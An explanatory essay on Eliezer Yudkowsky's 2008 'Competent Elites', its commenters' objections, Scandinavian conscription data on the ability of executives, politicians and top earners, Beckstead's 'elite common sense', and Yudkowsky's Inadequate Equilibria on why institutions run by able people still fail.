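# Yudkowsky's "Competent Elites" and whether able leaders make adequate institutions

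## What Yudkowsky claimed in 2008

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published a short essay, "Competent Elites", on 27 September 2008. He argued that the chief executives, investors and leading scientists he had met were far more able than their popular reputation suggests. In 2017 he published a book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, about systems that fail to deliver what everyone wants even when able people run them. The two works raise three questions: how able the people in high positions are, how well the systems they work in perform, and how far an outsider should defer to either. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. "Elites" here means people in high positions in business, finance, government or research. Yudkowsky did not rate these groups equally, so it matters which one a claim is about.

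Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and how to reason well. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was still called the Singularity Institute in 2008. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) introduces it as a non-profit that studies the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Even opponents acknowledge his standing in the field. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call him the AI safety community's central figure in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to people who say their company's work will destroy the world.

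The essay first appeared on Overcoming Bias, economist Robin Hanson's blog. It is part of *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an autobiographical series that covers roughly 2000 to 2003 and is mostly about his own mistakes. His ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* later included the series, but his contents list for the book omits "Competent Elites".

### The people he met

Yudkowsky's mistake this time was a cynical view of people at the top. He had picked it up from books and the general talk around him, and he had no business experience to test it against. He had supposed that executives rose by charisma and flattery. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies in the hope that a few will grow very large, had an even worse reputation. They were supposedly fools in suits who understood neither technology nor engineers, and who controlled large sums because they looked reliable to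 other people in suits.

Then he met Steve Jurvetson, a prominent venture capitalist, who talked fast, followed long chains of reasoning and knew a wide range of technologies. The two men once heard Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, compare defences against hostile nanomachines to biological immune systems. Drexler argued that living things fend off invaders without the whole community collapsing, so engineered defences could do the same. Yudkowsky thought the analogy was poor and waited in line to say so, but Jurvetson was ahead of him and took it apart more thoroughly than Yudkowsky had planned to. Jurvetson said that a trade-off between virulence and transmission keeps natural viruses in check, and that greater interconnection has led to larger pandemics. This is the most concrete evidence in the essay, because readers can judge the biology without having met Jurvetson.

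Yudkowsky next described a closed gathering of what he called the mid-level power elite. About half the guests were chief executives, mostly of technology companies, with a few from public companies or sizable hedge funds. In conversation they grasped difficult topics faster than most people, made fewer mistakes and took up other people's suggestions more readily. They also struck him as happier and "more alive". He suspected that journalists leave this out because readers do not want to hear that someone richer than they are is also smarter, happier and no worse morally.

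Yudkowsky, who says he is no professional in the matter, guesses that "functioning without recourse" is what makes someone an executive. An ordinary employee, or even an average manager, has a superior who can take over when things go badly, or at least point out an error. An executive in his sense has no such person and must finish the job anyway, even when it calls for something unusual. Yudkowsky thinks few people can do this and that most who want the boss's job would fail at it. He grants that many people hold the title without this ability, and he takes no position on whether executives are overpaid.

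Some commenters raised fair objections to the guess. Michael Vassar pointed out that executives have management consultants to check their work. Another reader reversed the definition, suggesting that successful executives might *always* have recourse, through a large network and a talent for shifting blame. The essay offers no evidence for choosing between these accounts, because Yudkowsky had seen executives talk but had not seen them run anything.

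Yudkowsky's other examples came from research. Rodney Brooks, chief technology officer of the robot maker iRobot and a former director of the MIT AI Lab, was known for the view that AI needs robot bodies and complicated reflexes more than it needs deliberation. Yudkowsky thought this a dreadful approach, but when Brooks spoke at the 2007 Singularity Summit, he came across as intelligent and original, and Yudkowsky placed him at Jurvetson's level or higher. Yudkowsky then asked himself what he was basing this judgement on, since it could not be Brooks's theories. Brooks had simply seemed formidable to him, though he remembered no striking insight from the talk and had not spoken to Brooks for long.

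He compared this with a visit to an ordinary AI conference, where he read posters and papers, watched talks and chatted with researchers over lunch. He thought these researchers were competent enough but far below the big names, and he left early. The comparison is uneven because he examined the ordinary researchers' work but set Brooks's work aside and judged him by his presence.

From this he drew up a rough ranking, with ordinary scientists at the bottom. Partners at lesser-known venture capital firms came next; they could hold up their end of an interesting conversation but did not sound very original. Ordinary chief executives ranked higher still, and he wrote that hedge-fund people also "sparkle with extra life force". People at Jurvetson's level routinely voiced interesting thoughts that were new to him. The few members of Congress he had met seemed about level with the lesser-known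 venture capitalists, so he praised elites in business and finance much more warmly than those in elected government.

Yudkowsky also used the ranking to explain why elites keep to their own company, which is usually attributed to snobbery. He thought even someone who only wants a good conversation has reason to do this, because the other guests at an elite gathering have already proved themselves, while an outsider probably won't be as interesting. He admitted that this is frustrating for an able outsider.

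### Why able people still get things wrong

Yudkowsky also considers why the world is in the state it is if the people at the top are so capable. He says that his sample may have been unusually good, and mentions that Congress makes a weaker showing. His main explanation is that error is very hard to avoid. He says a blunder becomes *surprising* only at an astronomically high combination of intelligence, experience and rationality, and that very clever people fall well short of it. He cites Einstein's religious views, and says he can easily imagine Jeff Skilling, the former head of the collapsed energy company Enron, sparkling in conversation.

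So the essay already separates ability from good outcomes. A failure at the top is weak evidence that the people there are stupid. Yudkowsky does not press the converse, but if brilliant people routinely blunder, then a leader's brilliance in conversation gives an outsider only modest grounds for trusting that leader on a hard question. His treatment of Brooks fits this, since he admired Brooks but still rejected his theories.

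However, this explanation concerns only individual psychology. It leaves out incentives and cases where many able people each act sensibly but the combined result is bad. A commenter named Grant offered a similar explanation, that clever people know they are clever, so they see little reason to trust common knowledge and hold on to original theories that are mostly wrong.

Yudkowsky also distinguished being smart from being smart enough to decide reliably in favour of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. One reader objected that this was a strange test of good thinking, because the choice was highly contested and critics had often cited it as evidence of his poor judgement.

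A day later, Yudkowsky's *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008) applied the ranking to his own field. It placed people at AGI conferences one level above the crowd at an ordinary AI conference and below leading figures such as John McCarthy, a founder of AI, and Peter Norvig, then research director at Google. Yudkowsky had learned over lunch that a man running a funded AGI project at a major corporation was a creationist, which persuaded him that nobody had to pass any test before starting such a project. He attributed this to selection, because by 2008 the strongest researchers knew how hard AGI was and worked on something else, which left the field to people who did not know how hard it was.

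The AGI researcher's money and senior post did not impress Yudkowsky, so he was not claiming in "Competent Elites" that every high position holds an able person. Whether a position does depends on what it selects for. He also warned that the picture could change if a breakthrough drew people of Norvig's calibre into AGI.

### His caveats and his readers' objections

Yudkowsky rightly called his sample extremely biased. He attended gatherings run by the sort of people who would invite him, and he talked to the guests he found interesting. Jurvetson often attended conferences on transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, so he was hardly a typical investor. Yudkowsky had no experience of the very top, which he identified with the World Economic Forum, and did not know whether people there were more or less impressive. He acknowledged that his whole experience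 might come from a tiny minority within the elite. He still made the statistical claim that ability is more common near the top than most people will admit in writing.

A later commenter objected that Yudkowsky had acknowledged the flaw in his method and then gone on asserting its results, a habit he had criticised in others. The objection has force against the ranking, which needs fair comparisons between groups, but less against the statistical claim. Several readers found the statistical claim close to obvious, and one asked whether educated people really doubt that chief executives and hedge-fund managers are cleverer than average. Yudkowsky answered that reporters do not portray elites as stupid but fail to stress their intelligence, which he considered one of the most important facts about them. He had expected more of an outcry, and conceded that perhaps everyone else had already known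 it.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying almost entirely on an intuitive sense that people were smart and quick, and that people at the top are good at giving each other that impression. He argued that one must look at something else to learn whether they are more productive. Another reader replied that Brooks, at least, had built real machines that did real things.

The next day, Yudkowsky accepted that his impressions might match the world's rankings only because both relied on the same cues. But he argued that some of what he had seen was hard to fake, since a person cannot bluff through a mathematical discussion and Jurvetson could not have produced a sound biological counterargument by charm. He had also met awkward people with strong mathematical minds and had not rated them lower for being awkward. He would not discard his judgement without a better standard to replace it.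 This is a reasonable defence of the Jurvetson story, but it does little to support his impressions of Brooks or of a roomful of executives who seemed more alive.

Other commenters offered reasons why a chief executive might sparkle without being exceptionally able:

- A commenter named Jeff wrote that boards choose executives *for* seeming smart and winning people over, so seeming smart is what a visitor should expect to find. He suggested judging them by what they had personally written or achieved.
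- Vassar, who agreed that such people were smart and happy, pointed to the halo effect, in which one attractive quality makes a person's other qualities look better.
- Another reader reversed the causation. Status and approval make people confident, confidence brings more status, and the sparkle may be a result of the position.

Yudkowsky himself wrote that the men at the gathering were noticeably taller than average, and that unless height is correlated with intelligence, something besides competence must have helped them rise. Readers replied that the two are correlated, but only weakly, at about 0.2.

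The strongest challenge to his sample concerned venture capitalists. A commenter named Boris asked about Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, whose view of them was much harsher. Yudkowsky said Graham had been one of his sources and had seemed trustworthy, so he was surprised to see none of the behaviour Graham described. He suggested that he might be meeting a select few, or that they might "turn evil when the moon comes out" and the terms of a deal are under negotiation, but he did not know. A later commenter, "mfh", thought the second explanation was about right, since Graham had described investors dealing with founders over money, and Yudkowsky had described them at conferences, where they are in effect marketing themselves. If so, both reports can be true, and neither man need have misjudged anyone's intelligence. Another reader, who had met many venture capitalists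 over eleven years, said they ranged from "narrow-minded morons" to brilliant thinkers.

The essay also appeared at an awkward time, twelve days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. One commenter called it an odd moment to praise the minds of the financial elite. Yudkowsky set a high threshold for which errors would surprise him, so his view is consistent with that failure, but it is also consistent with almost any other.

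A different commenter fully accepted Yudkowsky's claim about ability but denied that such ability helped. Someone visiting Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, might well have found its senior officials just as impressive. He argued that they failed because nobody is clever enough to run a planned economy, and that a large corporation is a smaller planned economy. Each layer of a hierarchy filters what it passes upward, so the person at the top makes decisions about an increasingly imaginary world. A more intelligent chief executive would work from the same bad information. The commenter proposed giving authority to the people who deal with the situation directly.

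## The case for trusting able people

Robin Hanson complained in 2008 that Yudkowsky should look at something other than how clever people seemed. Nordic military records make this possible. Sweden tested almost every young man for conscription at about 18, and researchers have matched the scores to the jobs and incomes those men had decades later. The confidence that comes with a high position, which one reader thought explained the "sparkle", cannot have affected scores from that age. The tests covered only men, and Swedish executives may differ from the American ones Yudkowsky met.

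### Test scores of people at the top

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018) studied 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point from 2004 to 2010. The army had examined each man over two days, measuring his height and testing his reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed him and graded his "noncognitive ability", which covers traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

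Heads of small companies scored about half a standard deviation above the average man in both cognitive and noncognitive ability. (A standard deviation is 15 points on the usual IQ scale.) The median head of a large company, one with assets above about $1.3 billion, scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability. On a measure combining both with height, he scored higher than 95%. Yudkowsky's statistical claim therefore holds for this group. But fewer than a fifth of large-company heads were in the top 5% for cognitive ability, and as a group they scored slightly below doctors, lawyers and engineers.

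Noncognitive ability was the best predictor of who became a chief executive, with a weight of 58% in the combined score, against 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. Adams and colleagues calculated that a centimetre of height counted for as much as 0.9 IQ points, which supports Yudkowsky's suspicion about his tall fellow guests. The interview grade for noncognitive ability is harder to interpret. The psychologists were looking for something close to what Yudkowsky called functioning without recourse, but they also gave credit for an outgoing character, which may well help a man impress a board at 50 as it helped him impress a psychologist at 18. The scores therefore do not rule out that boards choose people for the impression they make.

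The three traits also explained very little of the difference in how chief executives ran their firms, and only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

Yudkowsky thought less highly of elected politicians. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the same kind of military scores to records of everyone who ran for Sweden's parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010, over 200,000 people. Scores rose at each step from failed candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the population in cognitive ability, and members of parliament 0.84. Mayors' scores matched those of the heads of companies with 25 to 250 employees, and members of parliament scored between that group and the heads of larger companies.

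Family privilege explains only a small part of this. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings and found a gap in cognitive scores 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the general population. The income distribution of councillors' fathers almost exactly matched that of the whole country.

Swedish politicians do not trail business leaders by much, but the United States may be different. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* reports that about half of a broad set of American leaders had attended universities whose average test scores fall in the top 1% of ability. The share was lowest among members of the House of Representatives, at 20.6%, and highest among academics who went to the World Economic Forum in Davos, at 90.1%. That order fits Yudkowsky's impression of Congress. However, a degree from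 a selective university is a much less precise measure of ability than a test score, because it also reflects money, connections and ambition. Adams and colleagues argue that estimates based on university attendance have exaggerated how clever chief executives are.

The evidence on finance is less favorable than Yudkowsky's praise of hedge-fund people. Adams and colleagues found that Swedish finance professionals earned more on average than doctors, lawyers or engineers, though their scores were not especially high. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found no improvement in the industry's talent, on average or at the top, as financial pay surged. Neither study separates out hedge-fund managers, who are a small part of the industry.

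### Whether ability levels off among top earners

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) tested whether ability keeps rising with success by comparing the conscription scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Linköping University (2023), the lead author's university, concluded that people with extraordinary wages are no more deserving, on this measure, than people who earn half as much.

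Within weeks, Marko Terviö, an economist at Aalto University, made the same comparison using Finnish conscripts. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found a nearly identical curve for the lower 90% of earners but no levelling off above that. The average man in the top 1% of earners scored at the 80th percentile in cognitive ability, 12 percentiles above the average man at the 90th percentile of earnings. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024), a larger study, confirmed the pattern with more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. Ability rose most steeply among the highest earners, and almost none of them had very low scores.

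Terviö could not explain why Sweden would differ. He suggested that the two countries might separate wages from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich, or that some future high earners in Sweden had not tried hard on the test. The studies disagree more about how steeply test scores rise with earnings near the top than about how high the scores are. In the Finnish and Norwegian study, the top 1% averaged one standard deviation above median earners, which is close to where the Swedish curve flattens. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), linked the result to his own claim that top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart, though an average of one standard deviation is much more modest than that.

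### Where the other able people are

Suppose a group's average ability is one standard deviation above the population's, and ability follows a bell curve with the same spread in both. About 16% of the group would then be more than two standard deviations above the population average, compared with 2.3% of the population. People that able would be about seven times as common in the group, so a visitor like Yudkowsky could easily notice the difference.

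Now suppose the group is one person in a thousand. In a population of a million, it has 1,000 members, about 159 of whom are above the two-standard-deviation mark. About 22,750 people in the whole population are above that mark, so the group includes only 0.7% of them.

Assuming equal spread is generous, because Terviö found that scores were more tightly bunched among top earners. The middle half of their scores spanned 0.9 standard deviations, compared with about 1.35 for a bell curve of the whole population. With that narrower spread, only about 7% of the group would clear the mark, and they would make up about 0.3% of everyone who does.

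The Swedish records show a real case of this. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company head. About 18,000 of them worked in management, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies. For every man who headed a large company, more than 100 lower-level managers had better traits than the median large-company head. Adams and colleagues conclude that good traits may be necessary for heading a large company but are not sufficient.

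A high position is therefore useful evidence that someone is able, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that they are not. In the example above, learning that a person is outside the group lowers the chance that they are above the mark only from 2.28% to 2.26%, so there are many able people outside it, like the outsider Yudkowsky describes.

### Beckstead's elite common sense

None of this settles how far to *believe* the people at the top. The strongest case for believing them is *Common sense as a prior* (2013), an essay by the philosopher Nick Beckstead on LessWrong, a forum for discussing how to reason well. He recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they were trying to be accurate and had your evidence. He calls their combined standards of reasoning "elite common sense". It serves as a prior, the opinion a person starts from before looking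 at new evidence, and determines how much each piece of new evidence should count.

He breaks the method into three steps:

- Find out what people who are trustworthy by widely accepted signs think about the question.
- Work out what information and analysis you have that bears on it.
- Estimate what those people would make of your information, and adopt a similar view.

The signs he suggests include IQ, success in business or academia, respected intellectual achievements, and success in any highly competitive field that rewards good predictions and decisions. He proposes the top 10% of people with an Ivy League or equivalent education as a rough working group. He thinks readers should defer to specialists on subjects where these people would, such as physics or medicine.

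Beckstead warns against choosing people because they impress you, since they are likely to share your blind spots. He imagines relying on the 20 smartest people he has met, and concludes that the group would be too small and too much like himself. Yudkowsky's 2008 ranking has this weakness, because he rated people by how they struck him in conversation.

Beckstead agrees with critics that elites are wrong about many things. Much of his essay's force comes from asking instead, "how reliable is elite common sense compared to me?" Suppose the 2008 financial crisis had shown that the market is bad at pricing derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset. An outsider would still have no reason to trust their own prices unless they had grounds to think they were less prone to the same mistake. This is a good argument, and people who list experts' errors often overlook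 it.

Beckstead also offers positive reasons for trust. Research has found that combined forecasts are hard to beat, and pooling many people's views tends to cancel out individual quirks. People can also hold sound opinions without being able to defend them. Villagers in Java treated night blindness by dripping juice from a roasted lamb's liver into a child's eyes and then feeding the child the liver. The liver supplied the vitamin A the child needed, but the villagers did not count the meal as part of the treatment. Anyone who judged the remedy by the villagers' stated reasons would have dismissed it.

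### Why an unpersuasive argument should count for less

Beckstead thinks that when an argument seems overwhelming to someone but fails to convince trustworthy people, the failure is often good evidence that the argument is weaker than it seems. Some clever people become very good at constructing arguments without becoming good at finding the truth. Beckstead imagines the world's smartest creationist debating an ordinary high school student who believes in evolution. The student would lose badly but should hardly change his mind, because he knows that other people could have beaten him while arguing either side. He should look instead to what the most trustworthy people think. Beckstead therefore advises testing an unusual view by trying to convince such people rather than just out-argue them, since both sides of a debate often believe they have won.

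In the comments, Beckstead illustrated with numbers his view that you should weigh evidence by elite standards rather than your own. Suppose elite common sense gives a claim odds of 1 to 100, and you observe something that you consider 100 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. If trustworthy people would rate the same observation at only 5 to 1, the odds become 5 to 100, a chance of just under 5%. Using your own figure would give even odds, or a 50% chance, but Beckstead says reaching even odds requires evidence that counts as 100 to 1 by elite standards.

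He thinks the method is weakest when someone could gain a lot and lose little by ignoring conventional opinion, and the result will be known reasonably soon, as with some business ideas and scientific hypotheses. He is open to a few such bets even when nobody else is convinced. He also thinks the method is less helpful on subjects such as religion and politics, where few people try hard to be accurate.

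### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he was comfortable with elite opinion as a starting point, but that much of the essay treated it as a verdict no evidence could overturn. His example was the "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. He was willing to accept 40% as the elite starting probability that there is only one world, but he thought the arguments then lowered it to below 1%.

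Another commenter objected that great physicists had thought about the question for nearly a century without agreeing on many worlds. To be that confident, Yudkowsky would have to believe that most of them had missed his argument, had no similarly strong arguments of their own, or were far less rational than he was.

He also complained that the method left open which elite group to consult. Beckstead had cited a survey in which only 7% of members of the US National Academy of Sciences said they believed in God. Yudkowsky asked who had decided that scientists were the right elite for that question, when a person in the street might point to theologians or the Catholic Church. If people can choose the group after seeing its answer, the method will support almost any conclusion.

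Another commenter, Wei Dai, raised the example of the Blu-ray disc, which several film studios said they had backed because of its copy-protection system. One analyst expected the system to last ten years, but people broke it about a month after the first discs to use it came out. Wei Dai thought that most cryptographers privately considered such systems hopeless, but that the consultants advising the executives had no reason to say so. Beckstead replied that the executives should then have relied on the judgement of generally trustworthy people, and accepted that this might have given them the wrong answer. Yudkowsky said he would simply have asked a leading cryptographer. He suggested that Beckstead's rule amounted to taking your best guess about whom to trust, and that Beckstead should present it that way.

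Beckstead conceded that he should have stressed earlier in the essay that elite opinion was only a starting point. He was flexible about who counted as elite, but said people should choose their signs of trustworthiness in advance and keep to them. He would not relax the standards of evidence, because a person who adopts a prior must also accept the standards that come with it.

Beckstead then tried the quantum question himself, starting from a poll in which 18% of 33 physicists favoured many worlds. He adjusted for the arguments and for the views of people who impressed him, and arrived at a probability between 50% and 85%. Yudkowsky said that if the framework allowed this, he was essentially content with what Beckstead was doing, though still unsure about the essay's advice. Beckstead was not sure that his framework allowed so large a change.

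Their practical disagreement was therefore smaller than the essay suggests, and Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on one point. You can't look up what a broad coalition would think if it had your evidence, so you have to estimate it, and your own biases can affect the estimate. Beckstead admitted that everyone must begin from personal standards. But his question about comparative reliability still applies, because choosing the wrong elite to trust doesn't make your own judgment more reliable.

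### Whether ability protects against bias

The case for trusting elites would be stronger if able people made fewer of the standard errors of judgement. Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians scored well above average in cognitive ability and leadership, but those scores measure problem-solving and personality, not resistance to bias.

Beckstead separates the biases that cognitive scientists study, which may affect almost everyone, from the quirks that people pick up from their families, schools and political groups. Pooling opinions cancels out individual quirks but not errors that nearly everyone shares. He thinks his method can usually cope with shared errors too, because people readily accept that a bias is distorting their judgement once someone points it out. His example is scope insensitivity, the tendency to react to a problem in much the same way whatever its size.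 His only evidence is his own experience, and he allows that deeply held religious and political views may be an exception.

He also expects people to try harder to be accurate when a mistake would soon hurt them, but not necessarily when the risks and rewards are far off. Ability alone is therefore a weak reason to defer to someone about a distant risk. But an outsider who notices a widespread bias still needs some reason to think they are less prone to it than everyone else.

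## How able people can run failing institutions

In 2008 Yudkowsky blamed the failures of able people mainly on how hard it is to avoid error. He gave incentives a much larger role in *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017), where he asked when someone can expect to do better than the institutions around them. His answer depends far more on what a system rewards than on how clever its members are.

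"Competent Elites" does not conflict with *Inadequate Equilibria*, because the essay is about people and the book is about systems. In the book's fourth chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky writes that bad incentives usually leave systems "dumber than the people in them". He also recalls his surprise when someone took his complaints about scientific stagnation to mean that scientists were stupid. Neither that chapter nor the first mentions "Competent Elites".

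### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate systems

A price is efficient if you cannot predict its average movement. Yudkowsky's example is the share price of a large company such as Microsoft over the next few months. Thousands of well-paid people search for errors in these prices. Anyone who finds one can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price.

Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville, where 20,000 over-optimistic buyers compete for 10,000 houses while another 10,000 investors expect prices to fall. If Boomville were a company, these investors could borrow its shares and sell them, which would push the price down, then buy them back later for less. They can't do that with houses, so they can only stay away while the optimists set the price. This market is inefficient but inexploitable, meaning that outsiders can see the mistake and avoid losing money on it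 but can't profit from correcting it.

Adequacy is relative to a stated goal and a cost. A health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already taken the obvious opportunities to save that many lives at that price. Yudkowsky thinks medicine is often inadequate in this sense. His wife had severe winter depression, and the standard treatment, sitting in front of a bright lamp, had not helped. He found no published trial of much stronger light, so he spent about $600 on 130 LED bulbs and hung them around their home. Her symptoms mostly went away. One patient is very weak evidence for a treatment, and Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. But the lack of a trial did not prove the idea was bad, since researchers may have had little to gain from running one.

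Yudkowsky did not expect to get rich from the idea or to change medical practice. To explain why such gaps last, he describes a simplified academic world in which researchers compete hard for citations and funders for prestige. No one takes on a project that would save many lives but bring neither. If the researchers alone had the wrong incentives, one altruistic researcher could take the project to a willing funder. When both groups have them, an altruistic researcher can't find funding and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher.

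### Decision-makers who do not bear the results

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of failure into three groups, which he admits are somewhat arbitrary. In the first, decision-makers gain little from deciding well. His main case is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money and holding back the economy. Only the bank controlled the money supply, and its governors received no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who saw the mistake could not correct it, and share prices already reflected it.

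Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Slate Star Codex, made up scores to show how a central banker might see this. Tight money is the respectable choice, so the banker gets 10 points if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses. With loose money, the banker also gets 10 points in a boom but loses 10 in a collapse, because everyone will say the banker was reckless.

Suppose tight money gives a 20% chance of a boom, which makes it worth 2 points to the banker on average. If loose money raised that chance to 55%, it would be worth only 1 point (5.5 for the possible boom, minus 4.5 for the possible collapse). Even a brilliant banker who understood all of this would choose tight money if they cared only about reputation, though loose money made a boom almost three times as likely. They would prefer loose money only if it gave more than a 60% chance of a boom.

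### People who know better but cannot prove it

Some babies cannot digest food and need nutrition through a vein. From 1961 the fat in this feed came from soybean oil, which has a different mix of fats from breast milk. Yudkowsky quotes a popular health book by Jaminet and Jaminet that reports a 30% death rate by age four among babies fed this way. The book also describes a trial in babies who already had liver damage. Three of the 42 babies switched to fish oil died and one needed a liver transplant, while twelve of the 49 given soybean oil died and six needed transplants. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital, Boston Children's, could provide the fish-oil version, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

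The people who knew about this had trouble making others believe them. Yudkowsky compares their position to the market for used cars. Only the seller knows whether a car is sound, and a dishonest seller will give the same assurances as an honest one. Buyers therefore offer less, which drives owners of good cars out of the market and makes buyers warier still. Officials and the public likewise hear constant warnings about urgent dangers and can't easily tell which are true. Alexander guessed that perhaps 10,000 parents had a child with the condition, that a tenth of them would research it, and that a tenth of those could tell the real warning from the false ones, which would leave 100 people to persuade a national regulator.

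Yudkowsky rejects the cynical explanation that parents and doctors simply didn't care, because some parents drove for hours every month to collect the fish-oil feed from Boston. The other two causes also contributed. A large trial would have brought its organisers little fame, since journals favour discoveries over confirmations, and nobody could change the journals alone.

The regulator approved the fish-oil product in 2018, and researchers have continued to compare the fats. *David Geffen School of Medicine and Boston Children's Hospital Explore Infant GI* (Chasse, 2025) describes a comparison of soybean oil with a mixture of oils in infants. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the evidence at the time of his writing consisted of a few dozen small studies, but he thought that was a reason to run a large one quickly rather than carry on as before.

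### Bad equilibria

The third cause is a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, though everyone would gain by changing together. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, universities hire people who publish in prestigious scientific journals, so the best researchers send their work there, which keeps the journals prestigious. Publishers can then charge high prices for work that unpaid academics largely wrote, reviewed and edited.

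A simple game shows how this traps people. Suppose a large field has an old journal and a better new one, and authors value each in proportion to the share of colleagues who use it. If a share *x* has moved to the new journal, the old one is worth 2(1 − *x*) to an author and the new one is worth 3*x*.

| Share of authors who have moved | Value of old journal | Value of new journal |
|---|---|---|
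| 0% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 3.0 |

Moving is the better choice when 3*x* is greater than 2(1 − *x*), or when *x* is above 40%. If everyone moved, each author would get 3 instead of 2. But the first author to move gives up 2 for almost nothing, so everyone stays. Cleverer authors would stay too, because staying is the right choice for each of them as long as the others stay. Gradual change wouldn't solve the problem either, because at 40% everyone is worse off than when they started.

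The authors need a way to move together, such as a pledge that takes effect only once more than 40% have signed. Yudkowsky notes that a few editorial boards have done something like this by resigning as a group and starting a new journal.

Yudkowsky finds a similar trap among venture capitalists, whose minds he had praised in 2008. A start-up usually needs several rounds of funding. Suppose investors believe that successful founders have red hair. An early investor who thinks this is ridiculous may still refuse a blonde founder, because later investors might refuse her and the company would then run out of money. Those later investors may privately think the belief is ridiculous too. Some venture capitalists told him that this describes their industry's problems, while others had different explanations.

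Inadequate systems can improve. Infections from tubes placed in large veins once killed about 60,000 American patients a year. A five-item checklist could prevent at least half of these infections, but hospitals took many years to adopt such precautions widely. By 2015, infections had fallen by 43%.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

If institutions can fail in these ways, an outsider will sometimes be right to disagree with them. Yudkowsky argues against "modest epistemology", his name for the view that one should hardly ever trust one's own reasoning over that of experts or the majority. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, he cites Hal Finney, a software developer who proposed following majority opinion on most issues unless there were very good reasons not to. Beckstead's elite common sense is a similar but more selective view.

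The main argument for modesty is that a disagreement alone does not show which person is the better judge. If you think an expert is wrong, you might conclude that the expert reasons badly, but the expert can conclude the same about you.

Yudkowsky accepts that last point but thinks it leaves out the most useful evidence, which is how the particular system works and how well it has performed in the past. A person who always defers will trust a good central bank and a bad one equally. Yudkowsky wants people to reason in a way that would lead them to different beliefs if the facts were different.

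Yudkowsky sometimes trusts a system completely. He says that if he concluded a heavily traded share was mispriced, he would reject his own reasoning. He also says he has trusted doctors both too little and too much. He once feared that his girlfriend was having a stroke and could not understand why the emergency staff were so calm, but she was only having a migraine. Another time, he accepted a dermatologist's diagnosis of eczema for eight years, until he read that a fungus often causes dandruff and cured himself with an imported shampoo. He concluded that he should check his doctor's advice and also distrust his own judgment.

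Yudkowsky underestimated physicists too. When experiments had ruled out 90% of the possible masses for the Higgs boson, he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would find it. A physicist who had started out 90% sure that the particle existed, and who thought every mass equally likely, would have been about 47% sure after that search. Physicists then found the particle in the remaining range, and Yudkowsky paid the bet and stopped making others like it.

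His advice is also more cautious than his tone suggests. He thinks most people will substantially improve on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, and only after years of work. About once a year, they might combine other people's neglected ideas into something better for their own use. They can choose a side in an existing dispute between experts much more often, which he compares to picking the winner of a race instead of running it. He warns that anyone who looks for inadequacy will see it everywhere, whether or not it is there.

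### The reply from defenders of modesty

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes further than Beckstead. He argues that, other things being equal, you should give no more weight to what seems true to you than to what seems true to someone else. People can still think for themselves, because Lewis separates beliefs held "by my lights" from beliefs held after accounting for other people's views. Someone might be 80% confident on their own reading of the evidence but 60% confident overall. They should usually tell others the first number, so that nobody counts the same opinions twice, and use the second for their own decisions.

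The hardest problem for Yudkowsky is that people who wrongly think they are exceptions reason in much the same way as people who are right. Alexander describes a first-year biology student who believes she has had a Nobel-worthy insight into DNA. She can be fairly sure that it is wrong or already known, even if she can't find the flaw, because thousands of biologists would have wanted the prize. She could answer, as Yudkowsky might, that biologists have poor incentives and that she has checked the argument herself, but any crank could say the same. Yudkowsky responds that people who are awake know they are awake, even though dreamers don't know they are dreaming, but one reader remarked that he had once made that argument in a dream.

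A comment under Lewis's essay reduces the dispute to two claims. For Yudkowsky to be right, experts must be beatable fairly often, and outsiders must be able to tell reliably when they are.

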